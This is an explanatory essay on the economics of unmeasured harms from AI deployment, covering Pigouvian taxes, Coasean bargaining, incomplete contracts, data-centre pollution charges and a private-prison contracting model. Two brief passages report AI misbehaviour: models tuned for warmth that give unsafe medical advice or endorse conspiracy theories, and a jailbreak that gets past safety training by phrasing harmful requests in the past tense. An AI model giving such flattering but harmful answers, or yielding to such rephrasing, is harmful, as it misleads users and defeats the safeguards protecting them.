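# Economic models of unmeasured harms and externalities from AI deployment

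## Harms that no price or contract covers

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people outside the transaction and that its price leaves out. A textbook example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The factory pays for its coal and workers, but nobody pays the neighbours. Economists have studied such costs for about a century, and since the 1980s they have also studied a related problem: contracts leave out much of what later turns out to matter. Both theories apply to artificial intelligence because a company that builds or uses an AI system often makes decisions whose bad results fall on others.

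The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, gives the example of AI systems that can make sexual images of real people without their consent. The developer pays for engineers and computing power, but nobody's accounts include the psychological and social harm to the person depicted.

When no price or contract covers a harm, economists generally expect firms to do more of the activity that causes it, and spend less on preventing it, than is socially optimal. The social optimum is the choice that maximises total benefit minus total cost, counting everyone affected. How far firms fall short of it, and whether anything can close the gap, depend heavily on whether anyone can measure the harm.

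### Pigou's tax

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou compared what an investment returns to the investor with what it returns to society. The two returns differ when someone serving a paying customer also does a service or "disservice" to others for which no payment can be collected. In his examples, rabbits from one landowner's game preserve overrun the next farm, and factory smoke damages buildings and vegetables and makes townspeople pay for extra laundry and lamps.

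Pigou's list includes money spent on preventing smoke, rather than the smoke itself. This investment earns the factory owner less than it is worth to the town. Safety investment in AI (money, time or computing power spent on lowering the chance or size of harm from an AI system) works the same way. The company pays for all of it, but much of the benefit goes to strangers.

Pigou pointed out that when a harm falls on someone outside a contract, the two people who signed it cannot fix the problem by rewriting the contract. The state can fix it with taxes and subsidies. A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the external harm done by one more unit of an activity, so a taxed firm weighs that harm as if it were its own cost. Pigou's examples included taxes on alcohol and the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads that cars wore out.

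In the chapter, Pigou observes that some of these burdens translate readily into money and others do not, then deliberately sets the distinction aside as a formality. That may be harmless for laundry bills, but for many AI harms the difficulty of assigning a money value is most of the problem, since somebody has to set the tax rate.

Some losses to outsiders do not count as externalities. When a better machine lets a firm cut its prices, the owners of older machines lose money, but Pigou argued that buyers gain an equal amount from the lower prices. On that reasoning, a business that loses customers to a rival with better AI has suffered no external harm.

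People can also impose costs on themselves, called internalities, when they misjudge a product or lack self-control. *Regulating Internalities* (Allcott and Sunstein, 2015) models a buyer with a distorted sense of what a product is worth, and shows that a tax or subsidy equal to the distortion restores the choice an undistorted buyer would have made. The algebra is Pigou's, but the distortion is hard to measure. The regulator's own analysis of American fuel economy standards for 2011 to 2025 put the net private gains to drivers at $475 billion, which makes sense only if buyers badly neglect fuel costs or the market has some other flaw. But studies of used-car prices found that buyers take account of between 76 percent and all of their future fuel costs.

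AI products can produce both kinds of harm at once. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, although their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models. A user who likes the warm model, trusts it too much and follows its bad advice suffers an internality. If the user then spreads the conspiracy theory, other people bear an externality.

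### A worked example

Suppose a firm deploys q units of an AI service and earns 10q − q²/2 from them. The extra profit from one more unit is 10 − q, so each unit adds less profit than the one before. Each unit also does 4 of harm to outsiders, of which the available indicators measure only 1.

Left alone, the firm expands until the extra profit reaches zero, at q = 10. It earns 50, outsiders lose 40, and society as a whole is ahead by 10. The social optimum lies where the extra profit equals the extra harm: 10 − q = 4, so q = 6. Profit is then 42, harm is 24, and the total is 18. A Pigouvian tax of 4 per unit would bring the firm to that point. (The tax payment itself only moves money from the firm to the state, so it drops out of the total.)

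A tax authority that charges only for the harm it can measure will set the rate at 1. The firm then solves 10 − q = 1 and deploys 9.

| | Units deployed | Profit before tax | Harm to outsiders | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Tax on the measured part (1 per unit) | 9 | 49.5 | 36 | 13.5 |
| Tax on the full harm (4 per unit) | 6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |

At any tax rate t, the firm deploys 10 − t units, and welfare falls short of its maximum by (4 − t)²/2. Because the shortfall depends on the square of 4 − t, the first increases in the tax raise welfare the most. A tax of 1, which charges the firm for a quarter of the harm, recovers 3.5 of the 8 units of welfare lost without a tax.

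The formula is also symmetric. A tax of 7 is far too high, but it does exactly as well as a tax of 1, and every rate between them does better. So a regulator who knew only that the harm was somewhere between 3 and 6 would do better to charge 4.5 than to charge the 1 that the instruments record. However, a legislature might not pass a tax with so little evidence behind its rate.

The example favours the partial tax by assuming that the firm can respond only by deploying less. If the firm could also lower the measured harm by letting the unmeasured harm grow, the tax could leave outsiders worse off than having no tax. Economists call this shift of effort towards whatever earns a reward the multitask problem.

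Liability acts as a price charged after the harm occurs. If courts make the firm compensate the people it injures, the firm counts the damages it expects to pay among its costs. A firm that expects to pay 4 per unit deploys 6 units. If victims can prove only a quarter of their losses, the firm expects to pay 1 per unit and deploys 9, as it does under the partial tax. A court could make up the difference by multiplying its awards by four, but only if it somehow knew that three quarters of the losses went unproven.

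Liability doesn't require anyone to set a rate in advance, but each victim has to notice the injury, identify who caused it and prove it, and the firm has to have enough money to pay.

### Why the parties do not simply bargain

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that this framing is mistaken. Stopping A from harming B harms A, so the question is which harm to allow. If A and B can negotiate, they may settle it without a tax.

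In Coase's example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year, and three destroy 6. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the third steer adds $3 to the rancher's costs. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer the rancher up to $3 to keep only two steers, and a rancher who keeps the third gives up that $3. The third steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size and the law changes only who pays whom.

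The AI firm could strike the same kind of deal with outsiders. Cutting q from 10 to 6 reduces its profit by 8 and the harm to outsiders by 16, so both sides gain if outsiders pay the firm between 8 and 16 to make the cut. If outsiders instead have a right to be left unharmed, the firm can pay them between 24 and 42 for permission for 6 units. Many people dislike the version in which the victims pay, but Coase was asking about total profit minus harm, which is 18 in both.

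All of this assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". Somebody has to find the other parties, tell them what is on offer, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that people keep to it. A deal goes ahead only if it creates more value than these steps cost. If the amounts in the AI example are in millions of dollars and the outsiders are 4 million people, the deal creates $8 million of value, or $2 per person. If reaching each person and getting a signature costs more than $2, there will be no deal. Each person also has a reason not to pay, since the firm's restraint would protect them whether or not they paid.

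Bargaining is even harder when victims do not know they have been harmed. Someone who loses out on a loan because of a flaw in a model they have never heard of does not know there is anything to negotiate. People who are not yet born cannot agree to a contract. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, adds that bargaining breaks down when nobody can verify that a polluter has taken the precautions it promised. Much the same problem arises when an AI company promises careful testing.

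Coase argued that even where bargaining fails, doing nothing is sometimes cheaper than regulating, because regulation costs money, officials work under political pressure, and general rules catch cases they do not fit. But he also thought regulation most likely to help when a harm involves many people, as smoke does. Diffuse AI harms look more like smoke than like his example of cattle straying onto a neighbor's crops. Showing that regulation would cost more than it saves also requires an estimate of the harm, just as setting a tax does.

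### Unpriced, unverifiable and unknown harms

"Hard to price" can mean that somebody measures a harm but nobody charges for it, that the people involved can see it but cannot prove it, or that nobody has thought of it yet. These three cases have different remedies.

The electricity and water that data centres use are the clearest example of something measured but not fully charged for, and they are well suited to a Pigouvian tax. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that utilities already collect the usage data. Policymakers must still decide which part of the usage counts as AI and who along the supply chain should pay, and they may lack the political will to enforce payment.

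A harm is observable but not verifiable when the parties can see it but could not prove it to an outsider such as a court. For example, a retailer might run its customer service on another company's model. After an update, the retailer's staff and the model company's engineers both notice that the answers have become a little careless. Neither side could prove a breach in court, because the contract never defined carelessness. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect many such harms from AI. Full information about how companies manage risk is not public, harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. A tax on carelessness would also fail, because there would be no verifiable measure of carelessness to tax.

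There are also harms that nobody, including the firm, has imagined. As Bengio and colleagues stress, tests before release cannot anticipate every way a general-purpose system will fail. In their example, researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Until someone tried that, nobody could have written a contract to exclude it or set a tax to price it. Liability can in principle handle unknown harms somewhat better, because a court sets the price after the damage has appeared, but this works only if the damage does appear and can be traced to someone.

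Unverifiable and unknown harms are both unmeasured, meaning that no available indicator records them well enough to attach a payment or penalty. Better instruments can make a harm measurable, but a measurable harm is not always suitable for a tax. A company that pays a tax on discrimination, for example, has still violated people's rights. Faivre and Cen suggest that violations of rights, including discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for any tax.

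### Contracts with gaps

The theory of incomplete contracts deals with agreements that leave some actions or outcomes unspecified because the parties cannot foresee, describe or verify them. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) remarks that lawyers had long known that real contracts are incomplete, while economists' formal models still assumed contracts that specified everything.

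The founding paper is Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). It starts from the expense of writing a contract that states unambiguously what everyone must do and pay in every possible situation. There are too many situations, and terms about some things, such as how hard a manager works, would be useless because no court could check them. The contract therefore settles some matters and leaves out the rest, which somebody has to decide when they come up. Grossman and Hart call the power to decide them a residual right of control, and they define ownership as holding it. In their simplest illustration, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants another run, which the contract doesn't cover, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

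Gaps in a contract affect decisions long before any dispute, because people anticipate the dispute. Hart describes a power plant that could save on transport by locating next to a coal mine. Its contract will call for pure coal, but nobody can list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash may turn out to be the impurity that matters, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver ashy coal unless the plant pays extra. A plant that expects this may locate somewhere less convenient, where it depends on no single mine. It could also buy the mine. Residual control would then help the plant, but losing it would discourage the mine's manager. As an employee who needs permission to try anything, the manager would have less reason to come up with improvements.

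*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) illustrates the same idea with a numerical example. A chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to the one rich customer in the area. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef, skipper and customer must all agree before anyone benefits. The chef expects a third of the 240, or 80, and so does not spend the 100. If the customer owns the yacht instead, the people and their skills are the same, but the skipper is replaceable, so the chef expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine.

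In a well-known challenge to the theory, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that two parties who both know a fact can write a contract that makes them reveal it, even if no court could discover it. In Hart's retelling, the mine's manager announces what the coal costs to produce, and the plant either accepts the figure or challenges it with a lower one. If the plant challenges, the manager pays a large fine to a third party and is then offered a price for the coal halfway between the two figures. A manager who accepts must have lied, since the sale would lose money at the announced cost, and the plant collects the fine. If the manager refuses, the plant pays a fine for a false accusation. These penalties lead the manager to announce the true cost. A contract can then rely on facts that both parties observe as well as it can on facts a court can verify, so ownership no longer matters.

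Hart replied that eighteen years had passed and nobody seemed to use such schemes. Hart conceded that fully rational parties would use them and concluded that people are not fully rational, which is a large concession to make in defense of the theory. The objection has less force for harms to outsiders anyway, because the scheme needs two parties who both know the truth and have both signed the contract, and an outsider meets neither condition.

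AI contracts are usually between a provider, which develops a model and sells access to it, and a deployer, which builds a product on the model or uses it in its own work. No contract can list everything a general-purpose model might do. A provider that runs the model on its own servers typically decides when to update it and which safeguards to keep, while the deployer decides how closely to check the output. The people whom a bad output might injure hold none of these residual rights. Hart and two co-authors later formally modeled a similar situation in private prisons, where the contractor decides what the contract leaves open and prisoners live with the result.

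Even a perfect contract between an AI provider and a deployer would not protect people outside it because, as Pigou explained, firms do not bear the losses they impose on others. If the contract leaves a decision open, one of the two firms makes it, and either firm can ignore outsiders' losses.

### The International AI Safety Report and the economists' letter

Bengio and colleagues list market failures as one of four obstacles to managing the risks of general-purpose AI. They write that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Diffuse harms defeat bargaining. Delay weakens liability because compensation is paid late or never, and nobody can prove who caused a harm that can't be traced. Bengio and colleagues add that competition makes the problem worse, because a company that holds back a release for more testing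 risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar temptation. They regard it as uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate.

These arguments give the direction of the error but not its size. The discussion of market failures contains no estimate of how far safety investment falls below the social optimum, only the claim that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised". According to the same discussion, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, with limited evidence so far on how well these work over time. Firms can adopt such measures and still spend less than the social optimum, because a firm with a reputation to lose bears some of the harm itself and will pay to avoid that part.

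On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers published an open letter on AI and the economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), names Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as organisers and reports more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The letter is four sentences long (Associated Press, 2026), and Axios printed it in full. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of this change and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people and benefiting society.

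The letter's signatories propose no tax, liability rule or other particular instrument. The only risk they name is large-scale job displacement, and given Pigou's argument about old machines, they would need a further argument to show that lost jobs are an externality at all. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) goes rather further than the text. Bengio, who signed, was blunter in a separate statement, calling for democratic choices "rather than letting market forces play out". The other signatories include the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, companies that any tax on AI harms would presumably affect, so a letter proposing a specific tax rate would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

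## Data centres: pollution and power costs that can be measured but are not fully charged

A data centre is a building full of computer servers, and a large one can use as much electricity as a small city. When coal and gas plants supply that electricity, they release carbon dioxide, which warms the climate. They also release soot and other gases that form fine particles in the air. People downwind breathe these particles whether or not they use AI.

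Pollution from data centres fits Pigou's theory better than almost any other harm from AI, because meters record the electricity and scientists have studied the health effects of fine particles for decades. To set a Pigouvian tax, somebody has to estimate the harm from one more megawatt-hour (about a month's electricity for an American home), and a legislature has to charge for it.

### From electricity to dollars

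Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, starts from a commercial database of about 2,800 operating data centres. A hypothetical site in Virginia with 100,000 kilowatts of computing equipment illustrates the calculation.

1. **Electricity.** Annual megawatt-hours = (kilowatts / 1,000) × PUE × 8,760 × load factor. PUE is the building's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the load factor is the share of capacity in use, which Muller sets at 55 percent. With a PUE of 1.3, the site uses about 626,000 megawatt-hours.
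2. **Emissions.** For each pollutant, divide the emissions of all power plants in the grid region by the region's total generation, then multiply by the site's electricity use. The Virginia figures imply about 0.39 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or 243,000 tons a year for this site.
3. **Spread.** An air-quality model estimates how much sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and other emissions add to fine particles in each county.
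4. **Deaths.** Extra deaths = population × normal death rate × (1 − e^(−β × ΔPM)), where ΔPM is the added concentration of fine particles and β comes from studies that followed large groups of people for years. Take a county of a million people with 10,000 deaths a year, where particles rise by 0.01 micrograms per cubic metre, about a thousandth of the American air-quality standard. If β is 0.00639, the result is 0.64 extra deaths a year.
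5. **Money.** Each death counts as $10 million. Economists derive this "value of a statistical life" from surveys and from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. Each ton of carbon dioxide counts as $190 of future climate damage.

At Virginia's average damage of $92 per megawatt-hour, the hypothetical data centre does about $58 million of damage a year, $46 million through the climate and $12 million through air pollution. Nobody could tell which of a county's 10,000 deaths it had caused, so no family could sue, but a government could set a tax knowing only the total damage.

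### How large the damage is

Muller estimates that all American data centres together caused $24.6 billion in damage in 2025. They used about 250 million megawatt-hours, 5 to 6 percent of the country's electricity, so the damage averaged $98 per megawatt-hour. Texas and Virginia account for 30 percent of the damage, and planned sites would add $20.8 billion a year.

Climate damage makes up about 80 percent of the total, so the total depends most on the dollar value assigned to a ton of carbon. With an older federal figure of $50 a ton, the total falls to $9.9 billion. If data centres run at 75 percent of capacity instead of 55 percent, the total rises to $33.6 billion.

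*The Unpaid Toll* gave an earlier estimate in December 2024. Caltech's announcement, *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI*, gave the paper's main result as up to 1,300 premature deaths a year by 2030, with health costs approaching $20 billion. The researchers have since revised the paper and renamed it *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It now estimates the health cost at $6.7 billion for 2023 and between $11.7 billion and $20.9 billion for 2028, depending on how fast the industry grows. The high figure includes about 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. The estimates exclude climate damage but include illness and pollution from data centres' emergency diesel generators.

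Han and colleagues' estimate of the health cost is $38 per megawatt-hour, about twice Muller's $18 for air pollution. Muller counts only deaths and uses 2025 plant data for the main pollutants, whereas Han and colleagues use emissions projections that reflect the regulations of May 2018. A regulator could tolerate this disagreement. If the welfare loss grows with the square of the error in the tax, as in the earlier worked example, charging $18 when the true harm is $38 would still recover about 72 percent of the welfare that a perfect tax would.

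Both estimates assign data centres the average emissions of their grid region. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that the effect of new demand depends on marginal emissions, which come from the plants that produce the extra power. Nuclear plants and wind farms mostly run as much as they can already, so a gas or coal plant usually meets the extra demand, and the average understates the harm. Over several years, the average could understate or overstate the harm, since steady demand might keep an old coal plant open or pay for new wind farms. In *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that such large, constant demand changes how the whole power system runs.

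Regional averages also miss power plants on data centres' own land. According to *Data Centers Are Hotbeds of Health Risks*, a briefing from the environmental policy group EESI, developers are planning or building more than 90 gigawatts of such plants. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) reports that the turbines at one site created a pollution hotspot across state lines.

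AI's share of this damage is much less certain, because data centres also store photographs, run websites and mine cryptocurrency. Muller uses a 2025 estimate that AI accounts for 15 percent of data-centre energy to attribute $3.7 billion of the damage to AI. AI's share of that energy has probably risen since.

### Power bills and water

Households near data centres often worry more about their electricity bills. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of data-centre demand. The price of keeping generating capacity available in PJM, the power market that covers much of the eastern United States, rose from $30 to $270 per megawatt-day between 2023 and 2024, according to earlier research cited in *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026).

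However, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) found that data centres slightly lowered average American power prices from 2015 to 2024. Developers tend to build where they expect cheap power, so data centres would be associated with low prices even if they had no effect on them. The study therefore uses only differences in capacity that have other causes. On that basis, 10 percent more data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 percent, because a grid has large fixed costs and a big new customer helps pay them. This is consistent with the jump in PJM, because auctions set capacity prices in advance and customers pay them later, mostly after 2024.

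Even where bills rise, the increase may not be an externality. Suppose data-centre demand pushes up the wholesale price of power and a household pays $10 more a month for the same electricity. The power companies gain the $10 that the household loses, so this is a transfer, like the losses of the owners of old machines in Pigou's example. The household has a fair complaint, and a government might send it a rebate, but the $10 is not a cost to society as a whole. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) finds that higher wholesale prices add more to household bills than the cost of reinforcing the grid does. If so, most of the increase in those bills is a transfer.

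Building new lines and substations, by contrast, uses steel and labour that the data centre may not fully pay for. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on equipment for a data centre that ends up using 60 percent of it. If the data centre pays only for what it uses, other customers cover the remaining $40 million, and the company has little reason to ask for less equipment. Ohio's regulator now makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, as Faivre and Cen describe. In the example, this would cut the other customers' share to $15 million.

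Water use is easy to measure, but its harm is harder to value. HeraldNet's *AI ought to pay a price for its environmental damage*, an opinion piece, cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures that put American data centres' annual water use below 6 billion gallons in 2014 and at as much as 74 billion by 2028. The harm to neighbours from each gallon may range from none, if it comes from a full river, to a lot, if it comes from a shrinking aquifer. If the water company charges too little for scarce water, the shortage is a true externality, but a national total in gallons isn't enough to determine its size.

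### What to tax

Since July 2026 Virginia has taxed the electricity that data centres use. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $11 per megawatt-hour. The tax equals 12 percent of Muller's damage estimate for the state, and is less than the $19 in damage from air pollution alone. If data centres respond to price as the firm in the worked example did, the tax recovers about 22 percent of the welfare that a full charge would.

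An electricity tax also charges clean and dirty power alike. Muller's averages vary widely by state:

| State | Damage per megawatt-hour | Average commercial electricity price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | $152 | $110 |
| Ohio | $129 | $116 |
| Virginia | $92 | $95 |
| Texas | $89 | $86 |
| Oregon | $66 | $106 |

On these figures, moving a million megawatt-hours of computing from Iowa to Oregon would avoid about $86 million of damage, and the electricity would cost slightly less. Unlike a uniform national tax, a charge on emissions would give companies a reason to move, because the charge would be smaller for power from a cleaner grid.

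An emissions charge has to cover more than carbon. Han and colleagues simulated a large technology company shifting work among its 13 American data-centre locations. Minimising carbon alone cut emissions by 7 percent but raised health costs by nearly 3 percent, while minimising health costs alone cut those costs by 26 percent and carbon by about 1 percent. With carbon valued at $190 a ton, the carbon-only plan avoids about $80 million of total damage and the health-only plan about $115 million. Carbon does more harm overall, but the health damage varies more from place to place, so moving the work changes it more. With both a health charge and a carbon price of $200 a ton, the company avoids about $133 million.

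Other proposals would tax computing power, for example by counting FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that chips perform. Such a tax would reward a company for doing fewer calculations, but not for buying chips that use half the electricity per calculation or for connecting them to a wind farm.

A token tax is tied even less directly to the pollution. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write, and AI companies usually bill by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage surcharge on that bill. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count and report the tax due. If it could not verify the count from outside, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed, auditors would look inside the system.

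Irwin and colleagues propose the token tax to protect government revenue and workers, and do not present it as a pollution charge. It would work badly as one because it depends on the price of the service rather than the damage done. A typical chatbot query in 2025 used roughly 0.3 watt-hours, according to figures in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026). At that rate, a million queries do about $46 of damage in Iowa and $20 in Oregon. If the provider charges $1,000 for them, a 10 percent token tax takes $100 in either state. If the provider charges $5,000 for the same number of queries to a better model that uses the same electricity, the tax takes $500. The proposal also exempts AI services sold to other businesses and the training of new models, although both use electricity.

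Bornstein and Bedi would use tradable permits to reduce computation. In an ordinary cap-and-trade system, a government issues a fixed number of permits to pollute, and companies that don't need all of theirs can sell the rest. Bornstein and Bedi describe two ways to give out permits for free. "Grandfathering" gives each company a fraction of its past emissions, so a company that emitted 100 tons might get permits for 90. "Benchmarking" gives each company permits based on its current output and an efficiency standard. A company that serves twice as many users gets twice as many permits, so benchmarking limits pollution per unit of output, but total pollution can still grow.

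They object that a proposed electricity tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour would penalise data centres that run on clean energy. But permits for computation have the same flaw unless the regulator adjusts them for the source of power. They suggest the regulator could do this by giving extra permits to companies that use clean energy.

Taxes on tokens or computing also require a definition of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that governments are struggling to produce one. A pollution charge avoids this problem because pollution does the same harm whatever the computers are doing. Muller attributes about a quarter of all data-centre damage to 121 cryptocurrency mines, which a tax on AI would not cover.

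### Objections to charging

Companies may move to avoid a tax. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, warns that a tax on computing would drive investment abroad. A state tax is even easier to escape, and the move can increase the damage. On the figures above, each megawatt-hour that moves from Virginia to Ohio adds about $37 of damage. A national charge would prevent that move. Some work is harder to move abroad. Collyns (2026), in *Data Centers*, notes that companies can train models wherever energy is cheap, but need to answer users' requests from nearby to avoid delays. Collyns cites a Deloitte estimate that answering requests accounts for about two thirds of AI computing in 2026. The other third could still move, and carbon does the same damage wherever it is released.

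Power-sector rules may already charge for some of the harm. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reported that Virginia would rejoin the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon cap-and-trade system in the north-eastern states, in July 2026. If a fixed cap covers every plant that serves a data centre, more demand raises the price of permits and leaves total emissions unchanged. Adding the full $190 a ton would charge for damage that the cap already prevents. But Han and colleagues point out that Virginia's data centres also get power from coal plants in West Virginia, which is outside the system. Carbon permits also do not cover fine particles. Federal air-quality standards limit those, but the Environmental Protection Agency assumes that particles do some harm even below the legal limit.

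Muller calculates that if AI raises American output by just 0.5 percent, the damage from its electricity use equals 2.4 percent of that gain. This is a good argument against banning data centres, but not against charging them for the damage. In the worked example, society gained 10 when the firm was untaxed and 18 under the right tax. A company whose computing is worth far more than $98 per megawatt-hour will pay the charge and keep operating.

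Economists who oppose computing taxes usually have in mind taxes meant to raise revenue, rather than charges for pollution. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, judges such taxes by how much output and total surplus they destroy. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The Future of Tax Policy*, recommend distinguishing AI services sold to final users from AI that businesses use to produce other things. These concerns are sound for a revenue tax, but a pollution charge should fall on businesses and consumers alike, since both cause the same pollution, and it increases total surplus as long as the rate doesn't exceed the harm by too much. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers have started choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes are for.

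### Enacted and proposed charges

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten kinds of tax or fee on data centres and cloud services, including charges on electricity, emissions and water. Legislators had enacted few of them by late 2026.

| Charge | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data-centre electricity tax | Enacted in Virginia, until July 2028; proposed in Congress |
| Minimum payment for reserved grid capacity | In force in Ohio, as a utility tariff |
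| Carbon permits for power plants | In force in north-eastern states |
| Taxes on computing power or tokens | Proposed |
| Tradable permits for AI computation | Proposed by researchers |

US Senator Ron Wyden published a plan for a federal excise tax on data centres in August 2026 (Becker 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*). Days later, Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a bill to charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour (Thomson Reuters, *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*). Wyden said his priority for the money was to help people whom AI harms economically, a goal that does not depend on how much pollution a data centre causes.

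Several states have instead cut back existing tax breaks. Minnesota ended its sales-tax exemption on data-centre electricity in July 2025 (Marsden 2026, *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom*). Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reports that such changes could raise the cost of data centres by more than 7 percent. Ending an exemption removes a subsidy for polluting activity but does not charge data centres for the pollution they cause.

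Virginia's tax has a revenue cap that weakens it as the industry grows. BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* explains that if the tax raises more than $600 million in a year, operators get a proportional share of the excess back. At $11 per megawatt-hour, the tax reaches that limit at about 55 million megawatt-hours. Virginia's data centres used 46 million in 2025, and Muller counts another 75 million in planned sites. If companies built all of those while the tax lasted, the average charge would fall to about $5 per megawatt-hour, and further growth would not raise the industry's total tax bill.

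*Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) explains that the state also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. E&E News puts the value of the industry's exemptions at nearly $2 billion a year, more than three times the maximum the electricity tax can raise.

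## Private prisons: cutting costs where a contract cannot specify quality

A government that hires a company to run a prison can specify the number of beds and daily meals in the contract. It is much harder to specify when guards should use force or how skilled they should be at calming arguments, and no instrument measures either. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models how a private contractor and a public employee would each handle the decisions that such a contract leaves open.

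### The model

A prison manager can put effort e into finding ways to cut costs, such as hiring cheaper guards, and effort i into improving quality. Cost-cutting effort saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e). Quality effort adds β(i) in value, net of the improvement's running costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. The government and the manager can both observe all this, but neither could prove it in court, so the contract fixes a price for a basic service and leaves e and i open.

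The social optimum maximises c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i. At that point, one more unit of either effort brings a benefit equal to its cost:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

Here c′(e) is the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and b′(e) and β′(i) are the extra damage and extra improvement.

A private contractor controls whatever the contract leaves open, so it can cut costs without asking and keep the whole saving. Improving quality pays only if the government agrees to a higher price, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i, which gives:

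c′(e) = 1 and β′(i)/2 = 1

These conditions do not include the damage b. The contractor keeps looking for cuts until another unit of effort saves only 1, even though part of that saving comes from lowering quality. It also does too little to improve quality, because half the gain goes to the government.

A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change. The employee and the government bargain over the net gain, so a cut that does a lot of damage earns the employee less. But the government could replace the employee and still use part of the idea. If λ is the share of the gain that depends on keeping the employee, the employee receives half of that share and chooses:

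(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

Since λ is at most 1, the employee gets no more than half the benefit of any effort, and does too little of everything.

### The contractor and the employee in numbers

Suppose c(e) = 4√e and b(e) = 2√e, so every cut does damage worth half of what it saves. (Hart and colleagues assume that damage grows at least in proportion to effort. The square root keeps the arithmetic simple and doesn't change the result.) One more unit of effort saves 2/√e and does 1/√e of damage, which leaves 1/√e. At the optimum, this equals the extra unit of effort, so 1/√e = 1 and e = 1. The cuts then save 4, do 2 of damage and take 1 of effort, for a net gain of 1.

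The contractor solves 2/√e = 1 and picks e = 4. The cuts now save 8, do 4 of damage and take 4 of effort, so the net gain is 0. The contractor gains 4 and the government loses 4. A government that expects this can offer a lower price, but the contractor will still choose e = 4, because the price does not depend on its choice.

Even here, the cuts save more than the damage they do. Going from e = 1 to e = 4 saves another 4 and does only 2 more damage, but it also takes 3 more effort, which leaves a net loss of 1. Hart and colleagues assume that no cut does more damage than it saves, though they concede that leaving guards untrained might.

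In this example, the public employee always does better than the contractor when only cost cutting is considered. The comparison is closer when quality improvements are also included, which the table does by adding β(i) = 4√i.

| | e | i | Net gain from cost cutting | Net gain from improving quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Private contractor | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
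| Public employee, λ = 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Public employee, λ = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.75 | 2.19 |

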